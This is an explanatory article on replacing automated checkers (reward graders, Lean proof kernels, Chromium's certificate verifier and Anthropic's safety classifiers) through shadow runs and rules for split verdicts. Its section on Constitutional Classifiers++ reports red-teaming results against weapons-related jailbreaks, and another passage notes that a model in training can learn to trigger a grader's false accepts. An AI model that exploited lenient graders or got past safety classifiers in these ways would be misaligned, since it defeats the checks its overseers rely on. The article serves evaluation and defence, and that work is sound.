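# Replacing a verifier: shadow runs, split verdicts and retiring the old checker

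## Two checkers and the errors they make

A checker, or verifier, is a program, model or procedure that accepts or rejects an item. When a laboratory trains a language model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, a grader compares each answer with an answer key and gives a reward if the two match. The kernel of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write formal proofs, checks a proof and accepts it only if every step follows. A safety classifier reads a request to a chatbot and lets it through or blocks it. Normally nobody rechecks the verdict. The model learns from the reward, the theorem enters the library, and the chatbot answers the request.

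The incumbent is the checker whose verdict counts today, and the new checker is its proposed replacement. Replacing a checker is harder than most software upgrades because the checker is what would normally catch a fault. Tests fail if a new sorting routine is worse than the old one, but a new checker that is too lenient passes more items, which looks like an improvement on any chart that counts passes.

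### False accepts and false rejects

A good item is one that should pass, such as a correct answer, a valid proof or a harmless request. A false accept is a bad item that the checker accepts, and a false reject is a good item that it rejects. The false-accept rate is the share of bad items that the checker accepts. Recall is the share of good items that it accepts, so the false-reject rate is one minus recall.

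Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give examples of both errors in answer grading. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The model answered 0.028672 and the key had 448/15625, which is the same number. A rule-based grader and a small language model used as a second grader both rejected the answer. In another case, the key was −50 and the response had degenerated into a long run of empty answer boxes. The rule-based grader rejected it, but the language-model grader gave it a full score of 1.0.

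In proof checking, a false accept lets a "theorem" into the library without a valid proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a Lean checker written in Lean itself, describes the bugs that cause this as rare and as clustering around error conditions the developer never thought of, which are also the ones nobody writes tests for. False rejects can have more mundane causes, such as a memory limit. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, runs proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs. One checker, nanoda, gives each thread 16 MiB of stack memory by default, and some of the tests need more. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the arena records every nanoda failure as a rejection, so a valid proof that ran out of stack would count as rejected. The arena's operators raised the limit to 256 MiB.

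A safety classifier that screens requests to a chatbot makes a false accept if it passes a request for a nerve-agent recipe disguised as dialogue for a novel, and a false reject if it blocks a nurse's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous. Engineers in this field often use "positive" to mean "harmful", so they would call blocking the nurse's question a false positive. In answer grading, a false positive is a wrong answer that gets rewarded. The terms "accept" and "reject" avoid this confusion.

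Neither error rate means much alone. The arena includes a dummy program that rejects everything, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-reject"* reports that the program correctly rejects 42 of 42 invalid proofs but accepts 0 of 94 valid ones. Accepting an invalid proof is also the more serious error, so the arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept and uses wrongly rejected valid proofs only to break ties.

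### Why replacements tend to accept more

People notice false rejects more than false accepts, because an author has a reason to complain when a correct answer fails but not when a wrong one passes. An engineer who reads the rejected items also finds obvious mistakes within minutes. So the case for replacing a checker is usually a list of good items that it rejected.

In mathematics grading, hand-written matching rules tend to miss equivalent answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) reports that of about 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based grader, 38.5% were correct. This figure is a share of the rejections, so it depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, and it is not the grader's false-reject rate. *TinyV* adds a small language model that rechecks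 whatever the rules reject. Because this second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, it cannot reduce the number of false accepts and may increase it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in reinforcement learning. They found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models that write out a judgement mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Replacing rules with a model therefore tends to loosen the check, even if nobody intends it. On 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 false rejects and no false accepts for their rule-based grader, against 81 false rejects and 168 false accepts for a model grader. Switching to the model to recover wrongly rejected answers would have increased both kinds of error in that test.

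The tendency has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi list several. Rules that test only a stand-in for the property of interest err by accepting. Tests written by a language model mostly err by rejecting, and one reward model in their survey wrongly accepted only 2.0% of bad responses while rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Newness by itself predicts little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studies the replacement of one language-model judge by another and concludes that the newer judge may be harsher or more lenient. The newer judge is not reliably more accurate, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases on four datasets, and found a robust gain in accuracy at only one step, from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion one. Whether a new checker is looser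 depends on why the old one was replaced and what replaced it, so a team should measure this in each case.

### An example with 10,000 items

Suppose both checkers judge the same 10,000 items, of which 4,000 are good and 6,000 bad. These numbers are invented, though the old checker's recall of 86% matches the average that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based mathematics graders. A split verdict is an item that one checker accepts and the other rejects. We call it an old-only accept if the old checker accepts it and a new-only accept if the new one does.

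| | Both accept | Old-only accept | New-only accept | Neither accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 3,400 | 40 | 400 | 160 | 4,000 |
| Bad items | 40 | 20 | 140 | 5,800 | 6,000 |
| All items | 3,440 | 60 | 540 | 5,960 | 10,000 |

Both checkers accept 3,440 items and both reject 5,960, so they agree on 9,400, or 94%. The incumbent wrongly rejects 400 + 160 = 560 good items (the last two verdict columns) and wrongly accepts 40 + 20 = 60 bad ones. The new checker wrongly rejects 40 + 160 = 200 good items and wrongly accepts 40 + 140 = 180 bad ones.

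| | Incumbent | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| False rejects | 560 | 200 |
| False accepts | 60 | 180 |
| Total errors | 620 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 96.2% |
| Recall | 86% | 95% |
| False-accept rate | 1% | 3% |
| Bad items among those accepted | 1.7% | 4.5% |

The new checker makes three times as many false accepts as the incumbent, 180 instead of 60. One in 22 of the items it accepts is bad, compared with one in 58 for the incumbent. The usual summary figures still clearly favor the new checker, because it agrees with the incumbent on 94% of items and makes over a third fewer errors in total.

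Accuracy hides this because it counts both errors equally. Switching to the new checker removes 360 false rejects and adds 120 false accepts, so a team that considers a false accept more than three times as harmful as a false reject should keep the old one. Under the Lean arena's ranking, the old checker wins outright. Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. The new checker correctly accepts an extra 9% of the good items and wrongly accepts an extra 2% of the bad ones, so it makes more total errors than the old one when bad items outnumber good ones by more than 4.5 to 1. A harder problem set could shift the mix that far without any change to either checker.

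A measure from the theory of noisy rewards is misleadingly reassuring in the same way. If a checker's errors are random, the useful signal in training scales with one minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate, which Gupta and Joshi write as J. J is 0.85 for the old checker and 0.92 for the new one. But the formula assumes that the model in training cannot learn which bad answers get through, and they find in their survey that the worst training failures come from false accepts that the model can learn to trigger.

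Agreement is even less informative than accuracy because it doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. If the totals for the two kinds of split verdict were swapped, so that the incumbent alone accepted 540 items and the new checker alone accepted 60, agreement would still be 94%, even though the new checker would now be much the stricter of the two. The same problem arises with new diagnostic tests in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes two tests that each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%. Among patients the older test calls positive, Test A finds 40 of 59, while Test B finds 40 of 41. The guidance therefore discourages reporting overall agreement on its own.

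### Neither checker can serve as the yardstick

The example has separate rows for good and bad items, which no team has at the start of a replacement. Running two checkers side by side yields only the totals in the bottom row (3,440, 60, 540 and 5,960). Those totals fit both a new checker that is right on all 600 split verdicts and one that is wrong on all 600. According to the FDA guidance, poor agreement may mean that the new test is better or worse than the old one, and no statistical method applied to the agreement figures can show which.

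People already trust the incumbent, but treating its verdicts as the truth counts its mistakes against the new checker. The new checker would then appear to have 600 errors, made up of 540 false accepts and 60 false rejects. In 420 of these cases, the new checker is right and the incumbent is wrong, having rejected 400 good items and accepted 20 bad ones. Because the incumbent is perfect when measured against itself, no replacement can beat it. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) makes the same point about medical studies, where a new test can at best equal a reference assumed to be flawless.

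There is also a practical danger. Engineers who review the 540 supposed false accepts soon find that about three in four are fine. They are then likely to conclude that the incumbent was too strict on all 540, and so accept the 140 bad items along with the good ones.

Treating the new checker's verdicts as correct creates the opposite bias, because the incumbent then appears to have 600 errors and the new checker none. A study's design can introduce this bias unnoticed. The FDA guidance warns against benchmarks in which the new test's result determines whether an extra test is run, because a benchmark that partly depends on the new test will tend to agree with it.

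Both methods also miss the mistakes that the checkers share. In the example, neither checker accepts 160 of the good items and both accept 40 of the bad ones, and all 200 count as agreement. In the FDA's worked case, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211. Shared mistakes are most likely when one checker is derived from the other. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* cautions that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably has some of the same bugs.

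Camargo (2026), in *The Café in Amsterdam*, calls the first of these traps baseline capture. It happens when an incumbent stops being evidence that a demand can be met and becomes the definition of meeting it. Camargo separates two kinds of acceptance test. One passes any output that satisfies the demand D. The other passes any output close enough to the incumbent's, or in the extreme case identical to it. Only the second kind refers to the incumbent's output in its definition. Route-finding escaped capture because its demand, a path of minimum length, doesn't refer to any algorithm, so programmers have been free to replace Dijkstra's 1956 method ever since. In speech processing, Camargo argues, engineers who wanted faster hardware performance judged a new audio front end by whether it reproduced the old one's output, although they could have measured accuracy on the speech task.

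In one of Camargo's cases, several programs that verify Ed25519 digital signatures had inherited their rules for valid signatures, including a bug, from an obsolete build of one library, and they could disagree about which signatures were valid. The developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash fixed this by writing the rules down.

The essay is a consultant's research note with a handful of cases and no experiment on checkers. Camargo calls it a lens and credits software testing with much of the idea. It is thin as a theory of why fields stagnate, but it offers a good question to ask about an evaluation plan, which is whether the planned result mentions the incumbent. "The new checker matches the incumbent on 94% of items" does, while "the new checker accepts 3% of wrong answers" does not. Plans of the second sort are less common than they might be. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies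 in which language models decide whether software behaves correctly. Researchers compared the model's checks with checks already taken as correct in 52 of them, but only 13 involved planting faults to see whether the model would catch them.

A third checker can be used as the ground truth only to the extent that someone has tested it. Huang and colleagues treated verdicts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct, and compared them with human judgements on 1,000 examples. The two matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93. The error rates that Huang and colleagues report depend on this comparison.

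Camargo adds that an independent test may exist but cost too much to run often, and this is true of most checkers. A mathematician can work a problem by hand, and a pharmacist can judge whether a question about doses is innocent, but either costs far more per item than a grader, and few teams will pay for 10,000 such opinions. The bottom row of the table requires only the computing time to run both checkers on the same items.

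## Setting up the shadow run

During a shadow run, the new checker judges the same items as the incumbent, but its verdicts have no effect. The run gives a team the bottom row of the 10,000-item table, along with a list of the split items behind the totals. Mistakes in the setup can create disagreements unrelated to the checkers themselves and can hide genuine ones.

### The procedure

The first step is to give both checkers exactly the same input. The safest way is to save each item as the old checker received it and pass the saved copy to the new one. If one checker sees a model's whole response and the other sees only an extracted final answer, they will disagree whenever the extraction goes wrong, and the team will mistake the extraction error for a grading error. Anything that comes with the item, such as the answer key or the earlier turns of a conversation, also needs to be identical.

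The next step is to freeze the version and settings of both checkers and record them with every verdict. For a language-model judge, these are the exact model, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the score above which it accepts. If the provider updates the model during the run, the results mix two checkers, so a new count should start whenever the version changes.

The new checker's verdict must then not affect anything else. It shouldn't block a request or affect a reward. It also shouldn't delay the incumbent's answer, decide which responses a training run keeps, or be visible to anyone labeling the same items.

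The log should hold the item, both verdicts and both sets of reasons or scores. Reasons matter even when the checkers agree. If a proof contains two errors and the new checker detects only one, both checkers reject the proof, but they will split on the next proof that contains only the other error. Crashes and timeouts need their own category. If they count as rejections, as nanoda's did in the Lean arena, the new checker looks stricter than it is.

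Some checkers give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next. If a checker accepts an item with probability *p* each time, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an item it always accepts or always rejects and 50% for an item it accepts half the time. Running each checker twice on the same items measures this noise. If the old checker's two runs disagree on 80 of 10,000 items, an exact copy of it used as the new checker would also produce about 80 split verdicts, roughly 40 in each direction. In the earlier example, noise of this size could explain most of the 60 old-only accepts but few of the 540 new-only accepts.

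Running the incumbent against a copy of itself before connecting the new checker is a useful test. If the incumbent is deterministic, the two should never disagree, so any split verdict points to a fault in the setup.

Finally, each kind of item and each kind of disagreement should be counted separately. Suppose a million requests to a chatbot include 50 about chemical weapons. The old checker blocks all 50, and the new one lets 20 through. If the two agree on everything else, overall agreement is still 99.998%, but agreement on the chemical-weapons requests is only 60%.

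### Chromium's trial of two certificate verifiers

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends a certificate, which ties a cryptographic key to the website's name. The browser's certificate verifier tries to build a chain of signatures from this certificate to a root certificate it already trusts, and checks things like expiry dates. If the verifier accepts a certificate it should reject, an impostor could pose as a bank.

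Google's Chrome browser, which is built on Chromium, used to rely on each operating system's certificate verifier. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this made Chrome behave differently across platforms, so the developers introduced a common verifier, the Chrome Certificate Verifier. Before switching Windows and macOS to it, they ran it in shadow inside users' browsers.

In the trial code from Chromium (2018), the platform's verifier runs first and the browser acts on its result. Only then does the new verifier receive the same certificate, hostname and accompanying data, so a slow or mistaken verdict comes too late to affect the page. The code drops the comparison if the settings changed in the meantime. Two results count as equal only if the errors, the status flags and the certificate chains all match. The remaining comparisons fall into four categories, unless a filter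 removes them first:

| Category in the trial | Platform verifier | New verifier | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only primary valid | Accepts | Rejects | Old-only accept |
| Only secondary valid | Rejects | Accepts | New-only accept |
| Both valid, different details | Accepts | Accepts | Agreement |
| Both in error, different details | Rejects | Rejects | Agreement |

The browser adds every comparison to a count for its category. For these four categories, it can also send a detailed report. The report contains the certificate, the settings and both results (Chromium, 2019), which is most of what engineers need to reproduce the disagreement. The trial ran only in official builds, outside incognito mode, and for users who had opted in to extended security reporting, who may not have been typical. For example, if a company turned off such reporting on its computers, the trial would have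 missed the private certificates that the company issues to itself.

The developers also had to test the new verifier separately from the new list of roots that Chrome planned to trust. Otherwise, a certificate could pass one verifier and fail the other only because the two trusted different roots. Chromium's code change *Support Chrome Root Store on Mac* made this possible by adding a trial setting that selects whether the new verifier uses Chrome's own list.

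### Checking the same chain again

Two verifiers can find different chains for one certificate, and both chains can be valid. When the chains differ, the trial code therefore usually gives the new verifier's chain to the platform verifier and compares the results again. If they now match, the code attributes the original difference to the way the platform builds chains and counts it as ignored.

Suppose the platform verifier finds a chain through an expired certificate and rejects it, while the new verifier finds a valid chain and accepts. This is a new-only accept. On the second check, the platform verifier evaluates the valid chain and accepts it too, which confirms the new verifier's verdict without an engineer having to look at the certificate.

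This works because the chain contains the evidence for the verdict and the platform verifier can check every link itself. A similar shortcut would be riskier in mathematics grading, because if a new grader simplified a student's answer and passed the result to the old grader, the old grader could not check whether the simplification was correct. Even for certificates, the second check cannot find a fault that the two verifiers share.

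The code checks new-only accepts a second time, and some drop out of the detailed reports because the platform verifier returns a different verdict. It skips this check for old-only accepts, so none of them drop out this way.

### The list of ignored differences

The code also lists the differences that the developers expected, with eight rules in the version from Chromium (2021). One covers certificates that a user's computer trusts directly, without a chain, because the new verifier doesn't support direct trust. Another ignores differences in detail when both verifiers reject a certificate because they don't trust its issuer. Most of the rules don't add to the risk of false accepts, because they cover cases where the verdicts match or the new verifier is stricter.

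One rule, however, targets new-only accepts. Some Windows computers had an outdated list of roots, so the platform verifier built chains to an expired root from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt and reported an invalid date. The new verifier built a chain to the current root and accepted. The developers described this as a fairly common false alarm. Their rule is narrow because it requires a date error from the platform verifier and identifies both roots by their cryptographic fingerprints.

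Even so, the rule could hide a permissive fault, because it doesn't check which certificate had expired. If a bug made the new verifier overlook expired website certificates, it would accept an expired Let's Encrypt certificate on one of these outdated computers, while the platform verifier would report a date error. The roots would match the rule, so the browser would send no detailed report. There is no sign that such a bug existed, and it would probably have shown up with other certificate authorities. A broader rule that ignored all date errors would have hidden it with those authorities too.

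Chromium handled another expected difference more carefully. Some versions of macOS check certificates for revocation even when Chrome didn't request it. When only the Mac verifier reported a certificate as revoked after such a check, the trial code reran the new verifier with revocation checking turned on. It ignored the difference only if the new verifier then reported the certificate as revoked too. The rerun tests whether revocation checking explains the difference, whereas the Let's Encrypt rule only matches a pattern that usually has a certain cause.

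Lists like this tend to grow. An earlier version of the trial code (Chromium, 2018) had only two rules on the list and ran the second check of differing chains before applying it. The later version applies the list first, so a difference on the list never reaches the second check. Developers also removed rules, and a still later version (Chromium, 2021) marks three of the "ignored" codes as deprecated and adds one for Android. According to the same file, developers must not reuse the number of an old code, which keeps old logs readable.

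A team with such a list can audit it in several ways:

- Keep the full item for a random sample of ignored differences under each rule, and have someone examine them. Chromium counted ignored differences but sent no detailed reports about them, so a sudden rise would have been visible but hard to explain. Rules that cover new-only accepts should come first.
- Plant known-answer items, meaning items whose correct verdict is known in advance. For the Let's Encrypt rule, this would be an expired website certificate that meets all of the rule's conditions, judged by a copy of the new verifier with its date check disabled. If the difference lands in the ignored pile, the rule is too broad.
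- Rerun the stored items without the list whenever the new checker changes. A rule that was safe for one version can hide a fault in the next.
- Record which rule removed each item. When Chromium's second check left a difference that was on the list, the code counted it under the second check and not under the rule, so the totals for each rule were incomplete.

### What the trial led to

In February 2022, Chrome's security team presented its *Chrome Browser Update* slides to the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of browser makers and certificate authorities. After more than a year of experiments on macOS and Windows, the team concluded that the new verifier was comparable to the platform verifiers in outcomes and performance. A gradual release on macOS had already begun that month with Chrome 98.

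The slides give no counts for any category, so an outsider can't tell how many new-only accepts there were or how many of them engineers examined. "Comparable" also describes only agreement with the incumbent. The trial is good evidence that a shadow run can work at the scale of a major browser, but weak public evidence about the new verifier's false-accept rate.

In later slides, also titled *Chrome Browser Update* (2022), Chrome Security planned to make the new verifier the default on macOS with the platform's list of roots, and to introduce Chrome's own list afterwards. On Windows, it planned to introduce the verifier and Chrome's list together, which makes the cause of a problem harder to find. Chromium's list of release dates shows that the two became the default together on both macOS and Windows in Chrome 108, and on Android in Chrome 115. Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using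 either on iPhones.

### A lower flag rate can mean two things

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a shadow run to test a safety classifier on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is meant to stop jailbreaks. These are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The first stage, a linear probe, takes little compute and calculates a score from numbers inside Claude as it generates text. If the score is high enough, a second classifier that needs more compute examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

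The shadow run lasted from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 and used traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the first version of Constitutional Classifiers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Flagging a query rejects it, so a lower flag rate could mean fewer false rejects or more false accepts. Suppose 200 queries in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 190 of them and wrongly flags 310 harmless queries has a flag rate of 0.05%, the same as one that catches only 20 and wrongly flags 480.

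The 0.05% flag rate puts a ceiling on false rejects but not on false accepts. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the system wrongly flags at most about one harmless query in 2,000, even if every flag is a mistake. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, including any attacks the system correctly caught.

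Cunningham and colleagues used red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the questions. It succeeded on a question if the answer it produced met at least half as many points on a grading rubric as an unprotected model's answer.

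The paper gives results for four systems. The last-generation system judged requests and replies separately, while the exchange classifier judged each reply together with its request. The two-stage cascade put a classifier that uses less compute in front of an exchange classifier, and the production system replaced that first-stage classifier with the probe.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
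|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last-generation system refused the most traffic and also had the most vulnerabilities per query. The production system refused more traffic than the cascade but had fewer vulnerabilities per query, so the flag rate was a poor guide to how many attacks got through. In the table, the production system's refusal rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% measured for the last-generation system, whereas it is 87% lower than the published 0.38%.

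The red-teaming evidence is encouraging but thin. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The only high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. But at the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up only 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. At the cascade's rate, that would happen almost half the time, so the data barely distinguish the production system from the cascade. The questions and bounties also changed between some of the systems, so the red-teaming was not a fixed test.

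A bounty program can fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists. No participant found one for the cascade that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Outcomes that never arrive

The shadow run could not show what answers attackers got when the new system failed to stop them, but red-teaming did. In a shadow run, the old checker's verdict still determines what is released, so an item that only the new checker accepts is held back. For example, the chatbot doesn't answer the request, or the proof doesn't enter the library. If the item was bad, no accident or complaint will reveal the new checker's mistake.

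This makes later outcomes misleading as evidence. In the 10,000-item example, if every released item eventually proves good or bad, the team learns the truth about only the 3,500 items that the incumbent accepted, of which 60 were bad. The new checker accepted 40 of those 60, so it appears to make a third fewer false accepts. It actually makes 180, three times as many as the incumbent. The other 140 are among the 540 items that only the new checker accepted, and those items have no outcomes.

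Extrapolating from the released items doesn't solve the problem. Of the items that both checkers accepted, 1.2% were bad. At that rate, the 540 new-only accepts would include about six bad items, but they include 140. The incumbent rejected all 540, sometimes correctly, so they are not a random sample of what the new checker accepts.

If the incumbent is a classifier that monitors replies as the chatbot writes them, it may stop a reply halfway, leaving the new checker with only the first half. The new checker may accept that half even though it would have rejected the complete reply, and the log will then show a new-only accept that would never have happened in normal use. One solution is to finish the reply in an isolated copy of the system and have the new checker judge it there.

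A team therefore can't treat a few months without incidents in shadow as a sign that the new checker is safe. It has to use tests or human reviewers to judge the outputs that only the new checker accepts, before any are released. Releasing a small random sample to see what happens is an option only where a false accept does little harm, which rules it out for a classifier for weapons questions.

In reinforcement learning, the shadow run also doesn't measure how the new checker would affect the model. The model gets no rewards from the new checker during the run, so it can't yet learn to exploit it.

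## Rules for deciding when the checkers disagree

Once the new checker's verdicts start to count, a team needs a rule for items on which the two checkers disagree. If an item passes when both checkers accept it and fails when both reject it, the rule must cover two kinds of item, those that only the old checker accepts and those that only the new one accepts. The team can accept, reject or review each kind, which makes nine possible rules. Review here means adjudication, which is finding the correct verdict through a test, a person or other evidence independent of both checkers.

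The table applies six of these rules to the example with 4,000 good and 6,000 bad items. Reviewers make no mistakes except in the last row, where they are wrong about 10% of the items they see.

| Rule | Old-only accepts | New-only accepts | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent decides | Accept | Reject | 3,440 | 60 | 0 |
| New checker decides | Reject | Accept | 3,800 | 180 | 0 |
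| Both must accept | Reject | Reject | 3,400 | 40 | 0 |
| Either accepts | Accept | Accept | 3,840 | 200 | 0 |
| Escalate all splits | Review | Review | 3,840 | 40 | 600 |
| Escalate new-only accepts | Reject | Review | 3,800 | 40 | 540 |
| Escalate all splits, 10% reviewer error | Review | Review | 3,796 | 56 | 600 |

Every rule accepts the 3,400 good and 40 bad items that both checkers accept, and rejects the 160 good items that both reject. The rules differ only in how they handle the 600 split items. In the last row, reviewers accept 396 of the 440 good split items and 16 of the 160 bad ones.

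Reviewing only the items that the new checker alone accepts saves 60 reviews but loses 40 good items that the incumbent accepts today. A team could instead review those same items and keep accepting the ones that only the incumbent accepts, which gives 3,840 good and 60 bad items for 540 reviews. Everything that passes today would then still pass, which matters if people have already built on what the incumbent accepted.

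### What the both-must-accept rule guarantees

Under the both-must-accept rule, an item passes only if the incumbent and the new checker both accept it. Any bad item that passes is therefore one that the incumbent also accepts, so the combined rule cannot make more false accepts than the incumbent alone.

The proof assumes nothing about the new checker. Even if a bug made it accept everything, the rule would pass only the 60 bad items that the incumbent already passes, so the rule appeals to teams that haven't yet measured the new checker's false-accept rate.

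However, comparing totals assumes that the items stay the same under every rule. They often don't, because many systems ask the generator for another attempt after a rejection. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) describes a program that keeps requesting answers until every checker accepts one or the attempts run out. A stricter rule leads to more attempts, and each attempt is another chance for a bad answer to get through.

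Suppose half of a generator's answers are good. Out of 100 good and 100 bad answers, the incumbent checker accepts 90 good and 10 bad. The new checker accepts only 45 of those 90 good answers, but 9 of the 10 bad ones. On this fixed batch, requiring both checkers to accept cuts false accepts from 10 to 9. But if the system must retry until it has delivered 1,000 answers, the incumbent alone takes about 2,000 attempts and lets through 100 bad answers. Requiring both checkers takes about 3,700 attempts and lets through 167 bad answers, two thirds more, even though the incumbent also accepted every one of them.

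With retries, adding the new checker lowers the share of bad answers only if, among the items the incumbent accepts, it passes a larger share of the good ones than of the bad ones. In the 10,000-item example, it passes 98.8% of the good ones (3,400 of 3,440) and 66.7% of the bad ones (40 of 60), so adding it would help.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives the same condition for each further check in a chain. In one example, the checks accept 67% of good answers and 30% of bad ones on average. The first few checks help, but as more are added, the share of good answers among those the system returns eventually falls towards zero. This happens because very few good answers pass nearly every time, while more of the bad ones do. Han's evidence is mathematical and simulated, so it shows that extra checks can do harm but not how often they do in practice.

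Training also changes the items being checked, because a model that learns from the combined verdicts will produce different answers from one that learns from the old checker's verdicts.

Under the both-must-accept rule, only the 3,500 items that the incumbent accepts can pass, so skipping the new checker on the other 6,500 would not change any final verdict. A team should avoid this shortcut during a replacement, because all the new-only accepts are among those 6,500, and without them the team can't learn what the new checker would let through on its own. Running it on a random sample of the rejected items preserves some of this information with fewer runs.

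### When both checkers make the same mistake

How much protection a second checker adds depends on how often the two are wrong about the same item. Write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the false-accept rates of the two checkers. Under the both-must-accept rule, the joint false-accept rate is

*a*₁*a*₂ + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance of the two verdicts on bad items. It measures how much more often both checkers accept the same bad item than they would if their mistakes were independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) defines the error correlation between two judges in this way, as the joint rate minus the product of the separate rates, given the true label.

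For false rejects, write *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the two rates and *b*₁₂ for the share of good items that both checkers reject. The joint false-reject rate is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ − *b*₁₂.

The subtraction is there because the sum counts items that both checkers reject twice.

In the example, the false-accept rates are 1% and 3%. If the mistakes were independent, both checkers would accept only 0.03% of bad items, or about 2 out of 6,000. They accept 40, or 0.67%. The covariance of their mistakes is therefore 0.64 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all the joint false accepts. The joint false-reject rate is 14% + 5% − 4% = 15%, or 600 good items.

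The either-accepts rule swaps the two formulas. Its false-accept rate is the sum of the checkers' separate rates minus their overlap, 1% + 3% − 0.67% = 3.33%, or 200 items. Its false-reject rate is the overlap between their false rejects, 4%, or 160 items.

The separate error rates limit the covariance *c* but don't determine it. It can be no larger than the smaller rate minus the product of the two rates, a bound that *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses for pairs of medical tests. If two checkers have false-accept rates of 1% and 3% and both must accept an item for it to pass, between 0 and 60 of 6,000 bad items could pass. A team has to run both checkers on the same bad items to find out where in that range they fall.

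Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, use data from 1,309 patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Suppose doctors follow a both-must-accept rule and clear a patient only if both tests are negative, so that a missed cancer is a false accept and a false alarm is a false reject. Of the ten patients who had cancer, the first test missed one and the second missed two. If these mistakes were independent, the pair would miss about 2% of cancers, but the second test also missed the patient the first had missed, so the pair missed 10%. Adding the second test raised the number of false alarms from 129 to 177 among the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a reliable rate, but the data illustrate how a second check can add false rejects without removing any false accepts.

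Language-model judges share mistakes as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The correlation in the 10,000-item example is 0.38, but it covers only bad items, while the paper measured errors on all items. Yang and colleagues found that majority voting among language-model judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because the judges share errors.

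Han calculates that correlated mistakes raise the error rate proportionally more as checks are added. Suppose half of all answers are bad, and each check accepts 30% of the bad ones and all of the good ones. With two checks, 8.3% of accepted answers are bad if the checks' mistakes are independent, and 13.3% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.3. With five checks and the same correlation, 4.7% are bad, about twenty times what independence predicts. Han concludes that adding a checker from a different model family, or one that uses different evidence, helps more than adding another of the same kind. A new checker derived from the old one, like lean4lean, offers less of this benefit.

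A stricter voting rule has a limited effect if every voter is lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Even so, more than two thirds of the invalid feedback got through.

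### Strictness blocks the recovery of good work

If the team is replacing the incumbent because it rejects too much good work, the both-must-accept rule makes the problem worse. The rule still rejects the 400 good items that only the new checker accepts. It also rejects 40 good items that only the incumbent accepts, so false rejects rise from 560 to 600.

If a rule passes only items that the incumbent accepts, it can't produce more false accepts than the incumbent, but it also can't recover good work that the incumbent rejects, whichever new checker is used. To recover that work, a rule has to pass some items that the incumbent rejects, based either on the new checker's verdict alone or on evidence from somewhere else.

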